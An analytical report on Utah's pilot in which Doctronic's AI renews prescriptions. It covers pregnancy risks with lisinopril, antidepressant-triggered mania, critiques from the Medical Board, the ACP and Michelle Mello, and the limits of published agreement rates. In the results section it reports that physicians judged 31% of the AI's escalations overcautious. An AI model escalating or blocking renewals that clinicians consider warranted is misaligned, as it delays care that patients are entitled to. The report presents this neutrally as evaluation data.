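Lisinopril has a boxed warning to stop the drug as soon as possible once a woman knows she is pregnant. In the second and third trimesters, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers can damage the fetus's kidneys. Most of the amniotic fluid comes from the fetus's urine, so kidney damage can leave too little fluid. The lungs then may not develop, and some of these babies die. Thirteen entries in Schedule C contain a drug of either type.

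The danger of ACE inhibitors in the first trimester is less certain. Cooper and colleagues (2006) found major birth defects in 7.1% of babies whose mothers took an ACE inhibitor only in that trimester, compared with 2.6% of babies whose mothers took no blood pressure drug. Bateman and colleagues (2017) studied more than 1.3 million pregnancies and found no increase in birth defects after adjusting for diabetes and other differences between the mothers.

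A renewal in the first weeks of pregnancy therefore matters mainly because of how long the supply lasts. A woman who gets a 90-day renewal when she is five weeks pregnant has tablets until about week 18, a month into the second trimester. A 30-day renewal would run out around week nine, and the AI would have to ask her again.

None of the eight question headings in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic mentions pregnancy. Pregnancy would come under recent changes in health, but a woman might not think to mention it there. At five weeks she may not know she is pregnant, and could honestly say no if the AI asked. The AI would find more cases by asking for the date of her last period and whether she could be pregnant. Asking only whether she plans to become pregnant wouldn't be enough, since about four in ten US pregnancies are unintended.

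The dispensing record is unlikely to show that a patient is pregnant, because it doesn't include pregnancy tests or prenatal vitamins that she buys off the shelf. Her full health record would show it only after she has told a clinician.

The pilot's Schedule C lists pregnancy as a use for folic acid, so a woman could ask to renew folic acid for pregnancy and lisinopril for blood pressure in the same week. Software that compared the two requests would catch the conflict between lisinopril and pregnancy.

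Once the AI identifies a pregnancy in a patient taking lisinopril, it needs to get her to a physician quickly. Untreated high blood pressure is dangerous for mother and baby, so doctors usually replace lisinopril with a drug such as labetalol or nifedipine. Both are on the pilot's list of drugs the AI can renew, but it can't start a patient on either one.

### Antidepressants and the first signs of bipolar disorder

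Antidepressants can set off mania in people with bipolar disorder, and the labels of all 11 antidepressants on Doctronic's list warn about this. During mania, people sleep little, their thoughts race and they may make reckless decisions. People with bipolar disorder also have periods of depression, which often come first, so a doctor may reasonably prescribe an antidepressant such as sertraline years before anyone could recognize the disorder.

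Continuing an antidepressant is probably less risky than starting one. Viktorin and colleagues (2014) used Swedish health registers to follow 3,240 people with bipolar disorder who began taking an antidepressant. Among those who weren't also taking a mood stabilizer, the rate of mania in the first three months was nearly three times the rate before treatment. If someone becomes manic after years on sertraline, the cause may be the illness rather than the drug. The patient still needs care soon. A doctor would usually reduce or stop the antidepressant, whereas an AI renewal could continue it for another 90 days.

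A patient entering hypomania may feel better than they have in years and report that sertraline is working very well with no side effects, so asking whether the drug is working can mislead the AI. To catch this, the AI would have to ask about symptoms such as sleeping much less without feeling tired, or whether relatives have commented on a change in behavior.

Even well-designed screening questions miss many cases. Hirschfeld and colleagues' 13-item questionnaire for bipolar disorder detected 73% of cases among psychiatric outpatients in 2000, but only 28% when they tested it on the general public in 2003. Patients at a psychiatric clinic already suspect that something is wrong. Doctronic's users may be more like the general public in this respect, since they come to renew a drug, not to discuss their mood.

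If the patient has already seen a psychiatrist, the dispensing record may show a new prescription for lithium or quetiapine, and the AI could treat either drug as a reason to escalate. The Utah Department of Commerce lists mania as an automatic stop for Legion Health's AI, but Doctronic's contract doesn't list it.

### What prescribers think about complex patients

Clinicians' opinions of AI refills also depend on the patient. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe. For low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported letting an AI issue refills without a clinician's approval if the patient had no complex medical problems, but 14% supported it for the same drugs if the patient did. For high-risk drugs, support was at most about 5% for either kind of patient.

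The percentages represent about 32 and 19 people recruited through email lists, so they are a rough guide to what American prescribers think. They also measure opinion, not safety.

Most respondents wouldn't permit autonomous prescribing unless the AI stopped and called a clinician whenever its confidence was low. This would help when a patient's answers conflict, but it would do little for someone with hypomania who gives a clear and consistent account, because nothing in that account would lower the AI's confidence.

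### The Medical Board's letter

In its letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that a clinician has to reassess the patient at every refill, in part to look for contraindications, the conditions that make a drug unsafe for a particular person. This objection applies to every drug, so removing some from the formulary wouldn't resolve it. The Board didn't name any drugs or ask for a shorter list. It also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review every proposal before launch, and accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

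Eleven of the Board's 14 members signed. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day that it wouldn't suspend the pilot. It said a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The Department denied any financial interest and wrote that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch. It also complained that the Board had made its recommendation outside a public meeting, contrary to the intent of Utah's open-meetings law.

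This defense is reasonable for Phase One but much weaker for the later phases, when patients will get drugs before a physician has looked at their answers. The department argued that the AI does its own comprehensive assessment at every renewal. But the pilot is supposed to test whether that assessment is good enough to replace a clinician's, so the state can't use it as evidence yet.

The reply also did little to address the Board's complaint that nobody had consulted it. Alan Smith, the Board's chair, later said he was in effect told that members had no say, according to The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor* (2026). The state did invite the Board to examine the pilot's data, including how often the AI and physicians agree.

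### Criticism from the American College of Physicians

In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the Board about those agreement figures. It argued that the figures alone don't show that the AI is safe to use on its own across real patients and prescribing situations. Reviewing physicians had wanted more information before approving some renewals, which the college saw as a reason to keep physicians involved.

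The college also warned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. A physician who sees in the AI's summary that it recommends renewal may look less hard for a reason to refuse. If so, high agreement between the physicians and the AI partly reflects the AI's influence on them.

The college urged the Board to oppose automatic renewals until independent, peer-reviewed research supports them. It wants researchers to check whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly refuses patients, or serves some groups worse than others. The college sent a copy of its letter to Zachary Boyd, the AI Office's director, but neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have replied publicly. The state had already started an outside evaluation, which may meet part of the request.

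### Michelle Mello's commentary

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, is more sympathetic to the pilot. In her JAMA Health Forum commentary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she credits it with meaningful safeguards. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she wrote that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand" because Utah has a shortage of doctors. In later remarks in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she considered most of the listed drugs low risk and worried more that the state would keep expanding what AI may do.

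In March, Mello found little evidence of how well the system performed, and no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's own results. The state has since addressed part of this by releasing early results in May and commissioning an outside evaluation. It also lists Mello as a member of its health AI advisory group.

She also criticized Doctronic for disclaiming liability in its terms of service. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreed in May that this was a problem. The terms stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that the service created a doctor-patient relationship, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting AI renewals from the other two clauses.

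The state's slides for the Medical Board list updated liability terms among the pilot's improvements, so Doctronic has probably changed at least some of these terms. The company also says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. The change in terms matters more, because insurance is of limited use to an injured patient if the company can still deny owing them anything.

Her remaining concern is that patients will miss office visits. Doctors often use an expiring prescription to get patients into the office, where they can check for other problems. For a woman on the pill, that visit may be the only time all year that someone measures her blood pressure. Doctronic's contract requires periodic visits, but they can be by video, and a doctor can't get a blood pressure reading that way unless she has a cuff at home.

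### The harm from missed medication

The state and Doctronic point out that patients also come to harm when they go without their drugs. There is good evidence for this with antidepressants. Lewis and colleagues (2021) studied 478 people in England who had taken an antidepressant long term and felt well enough to consider stopping. They randomly assigned half to continue and half to switch gradually to a placebo. Within a year, depression returned in 39% of those who continued and 56% of those who stopped. Patients who run out stop suddenly instead of tapering, which can cause dizziness, nausea and anxiety.

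The evidence is much weaker for the estimate of 125,000 deaths a year, which the AI Office and Doctronic both cite. Matt Pavelle described them to Fierce Healthcare as "preventable deaths", while the AI Office's memorandum describes them only as "associated" with missed medication. The office cites a 2014 review article about health care costs, but the number has circulated since at least the 1990s, mostly through articles that cite earlier articles.

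An association of this kind can exaggerate what the drugs do, because people who take their pills reliably also tend to look after themselves in other ways. Simpson and colleagues (2006) pooled 21 studies and found that people who reliably took a beneficial drug had about 45% lower odds of dying than those who took it less reliably. People who reliably took a placebo had almost the same advantage. Since a placebo can't have kept them alive, much of the difference must come from differences between the people themselves.

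Utah has about 1% of the US population. Even if the estimate and Pavelle's figure of 30% for trouble getting prescriptions are both right, that makes about 375 deaths a year in the state, and easier renewals could prevent only some of them.

The argument that AI renewals prevent missed medication is strongest for drugs such as antidepressants and blood thinners. It doesn't justify renewing lisinopril for a pregnant woman, who needs a different drug.

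### Results from the first five months

The state published the pilot's first results in May. They come from reviews by Doctronic's own physicians during Phase One. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both reported the percentages. Applied to 1,000 requests, they work out roughly like this:

| What happened | Requests |
| --- | --- |
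| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician approved | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician approved on the information available | 22 |
| AI escalated, and the physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| AI escalated, and the physician thought it was overcautious | 87 |

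The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted something more, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then approved some of these, which raised total agreement to 97%.

The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned. That review could raise the score but not lower it. A second physician would probably have questioned some of the 655 renewals that the first approved.

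The 91% is a fairer measure, and the state's defense of it is reasonable. According to the state's slides, the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, so no system could be expected to score much higher. But neither figure would meet Legion's requirement of more than 98%, assuming the two pilots measure agreement the same way.

The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overcautious. That is a fairly low rate of false alarms for a system looking for rare dangers. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. The AI Office wrote in its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, that "we aren't rushing to see that happen". The office's caution is sensible, because a system that escalates fewer patients with headaches will also miss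 more patients who have auras.

#### Sample size and later results

News reports on the May results don't give the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare called the sample small. The AI had completed fewer than 600 requests by the end of September, so the May figures are probably based on a few hundred cases at most.

Six hundred renewals without a serious injury would not rule out serious harm, because the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 200. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported after about three months that no disagreement between the AI and a physician had rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only the problems a reviewer noticed.

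Injuries may also go unreported. Doctronic has to report any bad outcome it learns of, but a hospital treating a woman for a stroke might not know who renewed her pill, and would have little reason to tell Doctronic.

No findings from the outside evaluation appear to be public as of early December. The Next Web reported in July that Doctronic planned peer-reviewed studies for later in the year. The company must also give the state a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end, but that report may not be due until late 2027 if the state granted a full extension.

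### Why agreement rates can't validate the list

A single agreement rate for the whole pilot could hide poor performance on the few drugs that most need a good system. For example, physicians might agree with 94% of 450 renewals the AI recommended for allergy tablets, statins and similar drugs, but with only 64% of 50 it recommended for blood thinners and steroids. The overall rate would still be 91%, which is what the state reported.

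The pilot covers about 190 drugs and has completed fewer than 600 requests, an average of about three per drug. Requests are probably concentrated among a few popular drugs, which would leave many others with none. The results give no basis for keeping those drugs on the list or removing them.

Figures for each drug would help, but they wouldn't show how well the AI finds patients whose health has changed. Suppose 1,000 women ask to renew an estrogen contraceptive and five have developed migraine with aura. A system that approved everyone would agree with a perfectly informed doctor 99.5% of the time but miss all five. The pilot's reviewers could easily have missed such patients too, because they relied on the information the AI had gathered.

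Doctronic could test this without waiting for rare cases. Trained actors or another AI could pose as patients who are pregnant, hypomanic or newly experiencing auras, request renewals, and answer only what the system asks. The share of these cases that the system escalates would be more informative than another thousand ordinary renewals. Results from real patients would still matter, because actors may describe symptoms more clearly than patients who don't recognize them. The AI Office acknowledges in its memorandum that who chooses to use the service may bias the pilot's results in unknown ways.

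### The 99.2% figure

In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited its best-known statistic, which comes from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. In a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, its AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Pavelle and Oskowitz co-wrote the study, and The Next Web reported in July that nobody had independently reviewed it.

Deseret News (2026) listed the 99% match with physicians' treatment plans among the key points of its story on the renewal pilot's launch. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that the study had convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and had also impressed the Utah Department of Commerce.

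Urgent-care patients describe what is wrong, and the clinician works out the cause and chooses a treatment. Many patients who ask for a renewal feel fine, so the AI has to find out whether anything has changed since a doctor chose the drug. A system that is excellent at treating sore throats could still fail to ask a woman on lisinopril, which can harm a fetus, about her last period.

Matching treatment plans is also a loose test. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same cases, so in at least 18% the plans aligned although the diagnoses differed. This can be harmless in urgent care, where rest, fluids and a painkiller suit many complaints. When Doctronic's physicians reviewed actual renewals, their first reviewer agreed with the AI 91% of the time.
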